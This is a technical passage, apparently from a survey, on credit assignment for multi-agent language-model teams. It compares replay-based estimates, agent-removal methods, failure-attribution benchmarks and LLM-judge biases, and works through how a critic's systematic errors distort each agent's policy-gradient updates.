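| Team | Spread of true values (variance) | Noise of a 4-run average (variance) | Agreement of the two halves |
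|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents in a chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 2 agents, each writing twice | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 3 agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5 agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10 agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, while the differences between alternatives shrink by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, which hardly affects the answer. Under Chen and colleagues' noise model, two sets of replays for that agent would need about 65 continuations per message to reach an agreement of 0.5, compared with one or two in the two-agent chain.

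A low correlation between the critic's verdicts and the replay results can mean that the critic is wrong or that the messages are worth nearly the same. Splitting the replays in half distinguishes these cases, because if the halves don't agree with each other either, there was little difference for the critic to find.

### How well different estimates match the replays

Chen and colleagues tested C3 itself this way in the two-agent team, using Qwen3-4B with fixed weights for both agents. The reference was the average of 16 fresh continuations per alternative, which shared no runs with the estimates under test. On held-out decision points, they found these average rank correlations with the reference:

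| Estimate | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| A second set of 16 continuations | 0.73 |
| C3 with 4 continuations | 0.69 |
| A value network that learned from the same kind of replays | 0.29 |

Even 16 continuations do not reliably rank similar messages. If one plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, 16 replays of each will misorder or tie them about a third of the time. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore close to what replaying can achieve here, and C3 nearly reaches it with a quarter of the continuations. A critic that knew the true values could still agree with the reference somewhat better than the second set of replays does, because both sets are noisy.

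The value network was a small pretrained text encoder that read the input and one alternative, up to 1,024 tokens, and predicted the team reward. An ordinary value network predicts one number for the whole situation, so it would have given every alternative the same value and been useless for this test. The researchers trained the network on 400 decision points with 16 continuations each and held out another 100 decision points. Training it on two and four times as much data did not close the gap with C3. The network's 95% confidence interval never rose above 0.45, while C3's started at 0.59.

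The 0.29 doesn't predict whether a prompted language-model critic would do better or worse than this value network, and Chen and colleagues did not test one. A large language model could check the plan's algebra, whereas the network had only a few thousand results to learn from. But the network learned something from the replays about how this particular Actor reacts to a plan, and a prompted critic has no information about that.

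### What tests of prompted judges have found

The closest test of a prompted judge involves a single agent. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge each of the agent's turns as −1, 0 or 1. For the replay measure, Haiyue Zhang repeated the agent's action, tried four alternatives, and subtracted the average success rate of the alternatives from that of the original action.

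With three replays of each action, the median rank correlation between the judge's scores and the replays was 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168) over the 32 runs where it could be computed. A permutation test suggests that this agreement, though slight, is not pure chance. When Haiyue Zhang compared the judge's scores with a shuffled copy of them, the median improvement was only 0.026, and its interval included zero.

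With sixteen replays of each action, the median rank correlation between the judge's scores and the replay results was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. It could be computed for only 13 of the 43 runs, because in the other 30 the judge or the replays tied all four of the turns under study. The median is also less impressive than it looks. A judge that picks out the top turn but ties the other three gets exactly 0.775 if the replays agree on the top turn and rank the others without ties.

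The replays were also a noisy reference. Haiyue Zhang made two independent sets, with 27,520 continuations in all. The two sets agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (an ordinary correlation of 0.736) but poorly on the order of the 172 turns (a rank correlation of 0.330). One explanation is that only a few turns mattered much, so the large effects appeared in both sets while the small ones were ordered almost at random. The two sets agreed better within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.600 on the 29 runs where they could be compared.

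A more practical test redid one turn of each failed run. The judge picked the turn, and the best alternative at that turn was selected by replaying. On 30 failures, redoing the judge's turn led to success 3.5 percentage points more often than redoing a random turn, but the interval ran from 0 to 9 points, so it is unclear whether the judge's choices help.

These correlations compare different turns in a run, while Chen and colleagues compared alternative messages at the same point, so 0.114 and 0.69 can't be compared directly. ALFWorld also has no teammate who could misread a message. As far as published work shows, nobody has tested a prompted critic of a team against replays of that team's messages, although several of the training methods described earlier depend on such a critic.

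In the landing task in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, both judges essentially always agreed with the reward when one of the two landers had crashed, but only 62–66% of the time when one came to rest and the other ran out of time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* argues that the judges' preference was reasonable and that the hand-written reward contained details that were not part of the stated goal. A designer who finds a disagreement should therefore read some examples before concluding that the critic is wrong. If the team reward really is the goal, however, the replays are right by definition.

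### Removing an agent instead of replacing a message

Li, Tian and colleagues use a cheaper test in CCPO (Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization), the companion method to SEPO. It estimates an agent's difference reward by running the team without that agent:

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i}$$

Here $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the whole team's reward and $R_{\neg i}$ is the reward without agent $i$. In a team of a Thinker and a Solver, removing the Thinker means the Solver answers the problem directly. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the Thinker gets 1 when only the joint answer is right, −1 when only the Solver's own answer is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. A Thinker that contributes nothing to an easy problem therefore no longer gets reward for the Solver's success.

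The Solver cannot be tested this way, because the team produces no final answer without it. Li, Tian and colleagues instead reward it with a mixture of the team's result and the result it gets alone.

Removal answers a different question from C3. Take the planner and solver again, where the pair succeeds 80% of the time and the solver alone 50%. Suppose that half the planner's plans are careful and lead to success 90% of the time, while the other half are hasty and lead to success 70% of the time:

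| | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Credit by removing the planner | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Credit compared with the planner's average plan | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The two methods differ by 0.3 for both plans. That 0.3 is the value of having a planner at all, whichever plan it writes. Removal therefore measures the effect of the agent's presence, and any information it gives about the message comes from the team's own result. It rewards the hasty plan because the team does better with that plan than with none.

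The offset cancels out when the training method subtracts the average over attempts at the same problem, because all the attempts share it. It matters when credit is compared across agents or steps, because it differs between them. Chen and colleagues measured it at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where the first agent's messages had a strong influence and differed in value, the offset averaged only 0.02, but the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19. Some of this spread must come from the small number of runs at each point, which more runs would fix, but the true offset would remain.

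Removing a message also gives the next agent an input it would never receive in normal work. A solver that has learned to read plans may do badly with an empty message simply because it has not seen one before. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the change in the probabilities of what the later agents read, multiplied by the range of results those readings can lead to. They replaced the real message with either an empty one or a fixed placeholder and found no detectable difference between the two.

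Removing agents is still the right test for a critic that gives each agent one score for the whole run, as in SEPO, because those scores rate agents rather than single messages. The designer can check whether removing the high-scoring agents hurts the team most.

Li, Tian and colleagues also used removal to check a finished team. After training with CCPO, they removed the Thinker and measured the share of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

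| Model used for both agents | Full team | Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 76.0% |

The Thinker helped in all three cases, which suggests the Solver had not learned to ignore it. But the gaps were 23, 7 and 8 problems out of 500, from one run each. If the two measurements were independent, a gap of about 15 problems could arise by chance, so only the smallest model gives reasonably clear evidence that the Thinker matters.

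### Finding who caused a failure

A third kind of test uses human judgment as the reference. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of language models. For each log, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

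That definition describes a replay, but the labels came from three experts who read the logs without replaying any runs. They spent about 84 hours in total and discussed the difficult cases until they agreed. In the first round, each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. The labels also use a different comparison from C3. An error is decisive if a correct action in its place would have made the run succeed, even if the agent would never write that action. If every plan a planner can write contains the same misconception, the plan is the decisive error, yet C3 gives it a credit near zero because the alternatives are just as bad.

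Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy, but it identified the agent much less often. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently help.

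Naming the right agent is easier than picking the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may speak many times, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. A critic that gives each agent one reward only has to identify the agent, but a critic that scores single messages has to identify the step.

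By 2026, more elaborate methods had improved both figures substantially. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method called EMFA, which also uses GPT-4o. It works backwards from the failure through the messages that each step relied on and follows the errors forward again, marking where they first appeared and whether a later step corrected them. A separate branch looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. These two searches produce at most four suspects, and the model then judges which repair would have saved the run. CHIEF, another 2026 method in their comparison, also arranges the log as a graph of causes. The results below, in percent, are for judges that did not know the correct answer to the task:

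| Method | Agent, hand-built teams | Step, hand-built teams | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Step by step (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

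On runs from generated teams, which have at most ten steps, all three 2025 methods picked the right step less often than random guessing would. The halving method resembles the binary search that Yang and colleagues propose for failed runs, so its poor result is a reason to be cautious about that part of their framework.

The 2026 methods have several times better step accuracy on the hand-built teams, but about two out of three of their verdicts still name the wrong step. There are only 58 hand-built logs, and EMFA's lead over CHIEF is about two logs. The results may also understate what current judges can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. However, the three newer open models that Liao and colleagues tried all did worse than GPT-4o in most columns and better in none. EMFA's final step, which they call counterfactual verification, is also a judgment and not a replay.

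These results are also a poor forecast of a critic's accuracy in training for another reason. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the dataset contains only failed runs. Each one is known to include a decisive mistake, so the judge only has to find it. In training, a critic also reads successful runs, where it has to decide whether the planner contributed to the result and whether any message was a mistake that a teammate corrected. A judge could score well on Who&When and still wrongly blame an agent in every successful run. Replays can test verdicts on successful runs too, because a designer can take decision points from any run.

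Errors in single verdicts may matter less for debugging a team than for training one. On the hand-built teams, all three of the 2025 methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about particular logs. An engineer can therefore use their totals across logs to decide which agent to fix. In training, each wrong verdict goes into an agent's reward for that run.

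### Where replay is impossible

Chen and colleagues sort systems into three groups by what a restart can restore. In the simplest group, the record holds everything that matters, including the agents' long-term memory, each decision about who speaks next, and tool calls with their inputs, outputs, versions and side effects. A replay of such a system is exact apart from sampling noise.

Other systems have randomness that the replay can redraw from the same distribution, such as the output of a simulator that uses random numbers. The estimate is still right on average, but the extra randomness adds to $\sigma^2$, so the same precision requires more continuations.

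Replay fails when a system has hidden state, meaning something that affects the rest of the run but can't be restored or resampled. For example, a booking agent may have bought the last ticket, a customer may have already answered an agent's email, or a web page may have changed since the recorded run. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such systems, and they treat any system as hidden-state unless someone can show that it belongs to one of the other groups.

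Whether a team's run can be replayed from a decision point often depends on engineering. In the data-science team that MAPPA trains, agents pass each other files that aren't included in the text of their messages. If the designer saves a copy of the working folder at every decision point, a replay can start from the right files. An agent that uses a phone app is easy to restart if the app runs entirely on an emulated phone, but hard to restart if the app connects to a company's live server.

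Even with a complete record, a replay can differ slightly from the original run. Chen and colleagues cite Matteson (2026), who found that feeding a recorded text back into a model does not always reproduce the model's original state, because some hardware computes slightly different numbers depending on what else it is processing. The differences averaged close to zero, so they add a little noise.

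A replay also measures only how a message affects the reward being used. That reward reflects correctness when a verifier checks the final answer. When another language model grades the result instead, the replay shows the message's effect on that grade, and a critic may agree with the replays only because it shares the grader's biases. Tasks without a verifier, such as writing a report that a person will find useful, often have this problem even when runs can be restarted.

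When the state is hidden, the team's designer has only judgments from a language model or from people. The best available check on the critic is to build a copy of the task with simulated websites and customers, test the critic there by replaying runs, and assume that its accuracy carries over to the real task. This assumption is weakest for events that the copy leaves out, such as a customer answering in an unexpected way, and the designer has no measurements of those events to compare with the critic's verdicts.

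## How the critic's errors enter each agent's update

No critic will agree perfectly with the replays, so a designer needs to know which disagreements will harm training. Larger errors aren't necessarily more harmful. A critic that scores a planner 0.3 too low in every run does no lasting harm, but one that adds 0.15 to the score of every long answer can teach an agent to write worse answers.

### The part of an error that survives averaging

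Suppose that an agent takes action $a$, such as writing a particular message, in situation $s$. The credit it receives is

$$c = A(s,a) + e(s,a) + \text{noise}$$

where $A$ is the action's true advantage and $e$ is the average error that the critic makes about this action in this situation. The noise is whatever varies from one reading to the next, and it averages to zero. The average update is then

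$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the update that a perfect critic would produce. For the second, let $\bar e(s) = \sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\,e(s,u)$ be the critic's average error over everything the agent might do in that situation. This number is the same whichever action the agent takes, so, like any baseline, it adds nothing to the average update. What remains is

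$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(e(s,a) - \bar e(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

An error therefore misdirects training only through the part of it that varies with the agent's own action.

Take an agent that picks a short or a long answer with equal chance, where the short answer is worth 0.6 to the team and the long one 0.5. If one parameter controls the probability $p$ of the short answer, the average push on that parameter is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two credits:

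| | Credit for short | Credit for long | Push towards short |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| With a bonus of 0.15 for length | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.0125 |
| With a fixed penalty of 0.3 on the agent's role | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.025 |

The length bonus reverses the direction of the agent's update because it is larger than the true gap of 0.1. A bonus of 0.05 would only halve the update. With the larger bonus, the agent shifts towards long answers until it writes nothing else, and its average value to the team falls from 0.55 to 0.5. The fixed penalty has no effect, although it is twice as large as the bonus.

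A fixed penalty is harmless only if the agent can't avoid it. Suppose the critic penalizes only messages, and the team succeeds 40% of the time when the agent stays silent. The penalty lowers the reward for a short answer from 0.6 to 0.3, below the 0.4 for silence, so the agent learns to stay silent and the team's success rate falls from 60% to 40%. A cap on the reward scale causes a milder problem. If rewards can't exceed 1, a fixed bonus of 0.45 turns 0.6 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.95, which halves the gap that drives the update.

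### Subtracting a bad guess is safe

The same reasoning supports CCPO, which subtracts the Solver's solo result from the Thinker's reward. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged as long as the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. A separate solo attempt by the Solver meets that condition.

Their theorem also gives the baseline that makes the updates least noisy:

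$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}$$

Here $R$ is the team reward and $g$ is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over everything the agent wrote. The best baseline is an average reward in which attempts with a large $g$ count for more. Any other baseline reduces the noise if it is closer to $b^\star$ than zero is, with distance weighted in a similar way. In the example of short and long answers, $b^\star$ is 0.55. A fixed penalty of 0.3 is a mediocre baseline, but it still reduces the standard deviation of the push from 0.275 to 0.125, whereas a fixed bonus of 0.3 raises it to 0.425. Constant errors can therefore speed up training or slow it down without changing its direction.

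The full CCPO method also rescales the difference using running statistics and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover this step. If the running average is 0.2 and the running spread is 0.5, differences of −1, 0 and 1 become −0.98, −0.38 and 0.92. The Thinker's reward is then 1.30 higher for success than for failure when the Solver alone would have failed, but only 0.60 higher when the Solver alone would have succeeded. The ranking of messages for any one problem stays the same, because the solo result doesn't depend on the message. But problems that the Solver can't solve alone count about twice as much here, which may well be what a designer wants.

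Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) give the most general version of the baseline result in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. They show that one may subtract any baseline whose average, given the situation, doesn't change when one also knows what the agent wrote. The baseline can be random and can depend on the messages of teammates who work in parallel. It can also be the prediction of a poorly trained model, as long as that model doesn't read the agent's own message.

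This result suggests a cautious way to use a language-model critic. The designer hides one agent's message and everything after it from the critic, then has it predict the team's chance of success. The agent's reward is the verified team reward minus that prediction. If the true chance is 55% and the critic predicts 20%, the agent's updates are noisier than necessary but still point in the right direction on average. The drawback is that a critic used this way can only reduce noise. It can't reward a sensible step in a failed run, and doing so is one of the main reasons to use a language model as the critic.

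Ben-Gal and Tong point out that their guarantee does not cover the difference between two predictions, one made with the agent's message and one without it. The first prediction depends on the message, so its errors can vary with the message. The same applies to a critic that scores messages directly, as in LLM-MCA or MAPPA.

The rule also makes the choice among definitions of "contribution" matter less. Comparing a plan with no planner and comparing it with the planner's average plan gave credits that differed only by a constant, so both definitions train the planner in the same direction. Shapley values don't always preserve this direction. Ben-Gal and Tong show that, for agents that work in parallel, they do if the calculation averages over what absent teammates would normally write. If it deletes those teammates instead, only the comparison between the full team and the team without the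 agent is guaranteed to preserve the direction.

### Paying only the agent whose answer was used

In some teams, several agents answer the same question and a router picks one answer. An obvious scheme is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picked. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this winner-take-all reward is biased and calculate by how much. A language-model critic would assign rewards in much the same way if it credited whichever agent's work appeared in the final result.

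Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s expected income under the scheme. Since each reward goes to exactly one agent, the team's expected reward is the sum of all the incomes. The winner-take-all update increases $U_i$, whereas the correct update would increase the whole sum. The difference between them is

$$b_i = -\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \neq i} U_j$$

so the agent ignores the income that it takes from its competitors. Suppose that an agent's answers are right half the time, however it words them, and that its one competitor is right 90% of the time. The router prefers confident wording:

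| | Confident wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the router picks the agent | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Agent's income | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Competitor's income | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Team's success rate | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Winner-take-all rewards train the agent to sound confident, even though the team does better when it doesn't. The agent's update is biased because the error in its credit, which is minus the competitor's reward, varies with the agent's wording. If the router chose between the agents without using their answers, the competitor's reward would not depend on the agent's wording, and the bias would vanish.

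Ben-Gal and Tong checked this in eight small simulated systems where they could compute every average exactly. Agents trained on the shared reward closed 98.9% of the gap between their starting performance and the best possible, while agents trained under winner-take-all closed 84.8%. The winner-take-all agents finished lower in all eight systems.

Their experiment with nine language-model agents answers a different question. The agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and they solved grade-school mathematics problems. Three stayed untrained. The other six formed two groups of three identical copies, and within each group one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all payment, and one from an estimate of its contribution. To estimate the contribution, the researchers treated an answer as more likely to be right if more of the other answers to the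 same problem agreed with it, and corrected this guess using the grade of the picked answer. The copies in a group saw the same problems and the same picks, so differences between them came mostly from the signal. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, at the three learning rates that the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test:

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
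|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy trained on its estimated contribution beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these rates, 4 of the 10 shared-reward copies fell well below their starting accuracy, and none of the contribution copies did. But the router in this experiment picked at random, so winner-take-all rewards were unbiased, and the contribution signal's lead over them (21 of 30 comparisons) could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows the harm from noise but doesn't measure the harm from bias.

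The shared reward, the main alternative to language-model critics, is unbiased but gets noisier as the team grows. Before training, the estimated contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in a team of three, and 0.09 times in a team of nine. In a separate experiment with three agents, contribution signals brought no gain over the shared reward. A slightly biased critic might therefore train a large team better than the shared reward does, but a small team worse.

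An unbiased signal can also be too noisy to use. One version of the contribution estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each answer. With a confident trained router, this estimate was about 15 times as noisy as the shared reward.

### Which judge biases matter

Researchers usually measure the biases of language-model judges by asking them to compare two answers to the same question. The rule sorts these biases by whether an agent can change the error through what it does:

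| What the critic responds to | Harmless when | Misdirects training when |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Every message has the same length | The agent chooses how much to write |
| Order of presentation | Each role always has the same place, or the order is random | The order goes with the content, such as shortest first |
| Its own style | The bonus goes to an agent because of the model it runs on | Some of the agent's messages resemble the critic's writing more than others |
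| Confident tone | The tone never changes | The agent can choose to sound sure |
| The team's result | Success raises every score by the same amount | Success raises the scores of some messages more than others |
| Role or place in the chain | The workflow fixes who speaks when | The agent can choose when to speak or hand over |

A critic's preference for longer answers is the clearest danger. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compared their preferences with those of people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. When people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. These ties matter most because the answers' true rewards are equal,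 so the critic's preference alone drives the update. If the preferred answer earned +1 and the other −1, the longer answer in these ties would earn +0.37 on average for its length alone.

Newer judges may be less biased by answer length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found an effect of length about ten times smaller than in studies of judges from 2023, but it used only one set of instructions and one way of varying length, and it warns against generalising from the result. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers but that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Knowing that a critic is recent is therefore not enough to predict whether it will favour longer or shorter answers.

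Order bias is also large in some judges, but it is much easier to make harmless. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *Reliability without Validity* measured an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where 0 means that order has no effect. A critic that always reads the Thinker's message before the Solver's gives each role a roughly constant advantage or disadvantage, which doesn't affect training. Order bias can do harm when a program lists an agent's attempts in the order they finished. Short attempts finish first, so a preference for the first slot becomes a preference for short messages.

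The evidence on whether judges prefer their own writing is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text and found that they tended to give their own outputs higher scores. *Judging the Judges* found that judges did not consistently prefer outputs from their own model family. If the Solver runs on the same model as the critic, a constant bonus for its messages doesn't distort its training, though it would mislead an engineer who compares the agents' scores. The bonus does distort training when it is larger for Solver messages that read more like the critic's own writing.

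The effect of the critic seeing the team's result is less obvious. Suppose the critic adds 0.3 to every agent's score whenever the team succeeds, which amounts to adding 0.3 times the shared team reward. This bonus depends on the agent's action, because a better message makes success more likely, but it strengthens the update in the right direction. In the example of the short and long answers, it widens the gap between the credits from 0.1 to 0.13. It also brings back the noise and free-riding of a shared reward.

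### How far the remedies go

Shuffling the order of the messages turns order bias into noise, and asking for a verdict in both orders cancels most of it. The cost is a second call for each comparison. What it leaves behind can be worked out from the results of Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, who tested judges in both orders on JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding:

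| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.9% | 21.9% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 53.0% | 19.0% | 28.1% |
| JudgePanel (14B) | 68.0% | 14.6% | 17.4% |

Swapping the order reveals the verdicts in the last column, which a designer can count as ties. But Llama-3.3-70B is still wrong in both orders on more than a fifth of the comparisons, and shuffling doesn't correct those errors. Repeating the question doesn't correct them either, as the earlier discussion of rankings showed.

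Hiding the agents' names and models from the critic has limited benefit. It mostly removes a constant bonus or penalty for each agent, which doesn't misdirect training. The critic can still see each agent's style in its messages and tell when a message is a plan. It also needs to know each agent's job to judge whether the agent did it. Hiding identities is more useful when people compare the scores of different agents, or when an agent can claim a role or name in its own message.

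Several judges reduce the errors that they don't share. If each of $m$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, the average of their scores has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. The choice of judges therefore matters as much as the number. If the length biases in *PRIMEAPE* simply averaged, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B together would favour length by 10.6 points, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B would favour it by 4.7.

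Judges can also discuss a case before deciding. Qian and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, to write out such a discussion. They recorded panels of models that judged pairs of answers and argued about their disagreements, and kept about 8,500 transcripts whose verdicts matched human labels. They trained the model on these transcripts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, training on discussions gave 83.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences in content, compared with 78.6% for training on independent votes. On RewardBench, an easier set, the gap was only one point.

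Trained judges do not transfer reliably to new kinds of task. Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialised judge, scored 90.5% on RewardBench but 65.8% on JudgeBench. Qian and colleagues raised their own model's JudgeBench score from 74.5% to 77.9% by training it further on a few hundred labelled examples from related datasets. A designer might test about that many messages by replay before training a team, so the replays could perhaps supply the labels. A critic trained this way would learn what helps this particular team instead of what people prefer in general. Nobody in this literature appears to have tried this.

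The designer can also use replays to correct the critic's scores directly. At each decision point, the designer subtracts each message's measured value from the critic's score and checks whether the remainder rises with length, confidence or some other feature. In the example of short and long answers, the remainder would be 0.15 higher for long answers, and subtracting 0.15 from every long answer's credit would correct the update. Only differences between scores at the same decision point matter, so a uniformly harsh critic needs no correction. This method fixes only the biases the designer checks for, and an agent may learn to exploit others during training.

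### How one error reaches the rest of the team

If credits must add up to the team's result, an error in one agent's credit changes the others' credits too. Suppose three agents each deserve 0.3 of a result of 0.9, and the critic gives the first agent 0.5. The other two share the remaining 0.4, so each gets 0.2, which is 0.1 less than it deserves.

Whether the loss harms the other two depends on whether they can influence the error. Suppose the critic gives the first agent too much reward only when that agent writes a long message. If all three work in parallel, the second agent can't affect that choice, and its occasional loss of 0.1 is only noise. But if the second agent writes before the first, its message may influence how much the first one writes. Suppose a detailed message leads to a long reply 80% of the time and a brief one does 20% of the time. The second agent then loses 0.08 on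 average for being detailed and 0.02 for being brief. If the detailed message is really worth 0.03 more to the team, the extra loss of 0.06 outweighs that advantage, and the second agent learns to write the worse message.

Yang and colleagues propose splitting a fixed credit among one agent's messages. A labelling error then can't change the agent's total credit, but it can still give individual messages the wrong reward. Suppose the solver has a Shapley value of 0.55 and sends three equally useful messages, so each should earn 0.18. If the judge labels the longest one +1 and the others 0, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the longest earns 0.37 and the others 0.09 each. The total is still 0.55, but the longest message receives twice the reinforcement it should. A judge that consistently makes this mistake teaches the solver to write long messages.

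A team usually has one critic, so its errors also reach all the agents at once. Separate calls for each agent reduce accidental misreadings that affect the whole team, but they don't change the critic's habits. If the critic likes long messages, it trains the Thinker and the Solver to write long messages at the same time, and each then adapts to a partner who has learned the wrong thing. Suppose that the team's success rate depends on both agents' choices:

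| | Solver writes short | Solver writes long |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker writes short | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thinker writes long | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If both agents start by choosing between short and long messages at random and learn from the true success rate, short messages from the Thinker succeed more often (0.7 against 0.6 on average). As the Thinker writes more of them, short answers become better for the Solver too, and the team settles at a success rate of 0.8. If both agents' credits include a bonus of 0.15 for length, long messages earn more credit for each agent, and the team settles at 0.7.

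Even if the critic becomes perfect at that point, both agents keep writing long messages, because neither does better by switching alone. Success falls to 0.6 if only the Thinker switches to short messages and to 0.5 if only the Solver does. A designer who discovers the critic's bias late in training may have to restart from an earlier version of the agents.

Individual errors can also be too small to notice. In large teams with winner-take-all payment, each agent has little effect on the router, so its own bias is small. Ben-Gal and Tong raise the open question of whether the agents together might still move towards the wrong behaviour.

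### When normalisation removes the limit on the critic

Group normalisation can cancel SEPO's limit of 0.2 on how far judgments may move the verified result. Suppose that a team attempts a problem four times, succeeds every time, and one agent's rewards are 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.0158, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.0158} \approx +1.26, \quad -1.26, \quad +0.63, \quad -0.63$$

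The limit on the critic's adjustments does not change these advantages. If the adjustments were ten times smaller, their standard deviation would be too, and dividing by it would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The verifier gave every attempt the same score, yet the agent receives updates as large as if some had succeeded and others had failed, and the critic's adjustments alone determine the direction of those updates.

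The critic's preferences have less effect in a group with both successes and failures. If the fourth attempt had failed and earned −0.99, the advantages would be +0.60, +0.55, +0.58 and −1.73. The critic's preference between the first two attempts would then separate their advantages by 0.05, compared with 2.53 before.

If a team attempts each problem four times and succeeds half the time, all four attempts succeed on about 6% of problems. That share rises to 41% at a success rate of 80% and to 66% at 90%. With a plain team reward, the agents learn nothing from these problems because all four attempts score the same. A critic can still score them differently, so its influence grows as the team improves. A good critic would make these problems useful for training, but a biased one would train the agents on its bias, with no verified difference between the attempts to counteract it.

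It is unclear whether this happened in SEPO's experiments. Appendix C of the paper by Li, Tian and colleagues defines SEPO's reward without dividing it by the spread, but divides CCPO's by the standard deviation over attempts at the same problem. According to the main text, whichever training algorithm uses the rewards also normalises them, and the listed settings include four attempts per problem. If that normalisation is the standard GRPO step, it removes SEPO's limit of 0.2 whenever all four attempts end the same way.

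Dividing by the spread also falls outside the baseline theorem, which covers only subtraction. Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise in updates from one of their contribution signals. It was 0.73 times that of the shared reward when they only subtracted the group's average, and 1.92 times when they also divided by the spread, as GRPO does. A likely reason is that groups with identical results contribute nothing to the update under a shared reward, while division scales small differences in the contribution signal up to the size of large ones.

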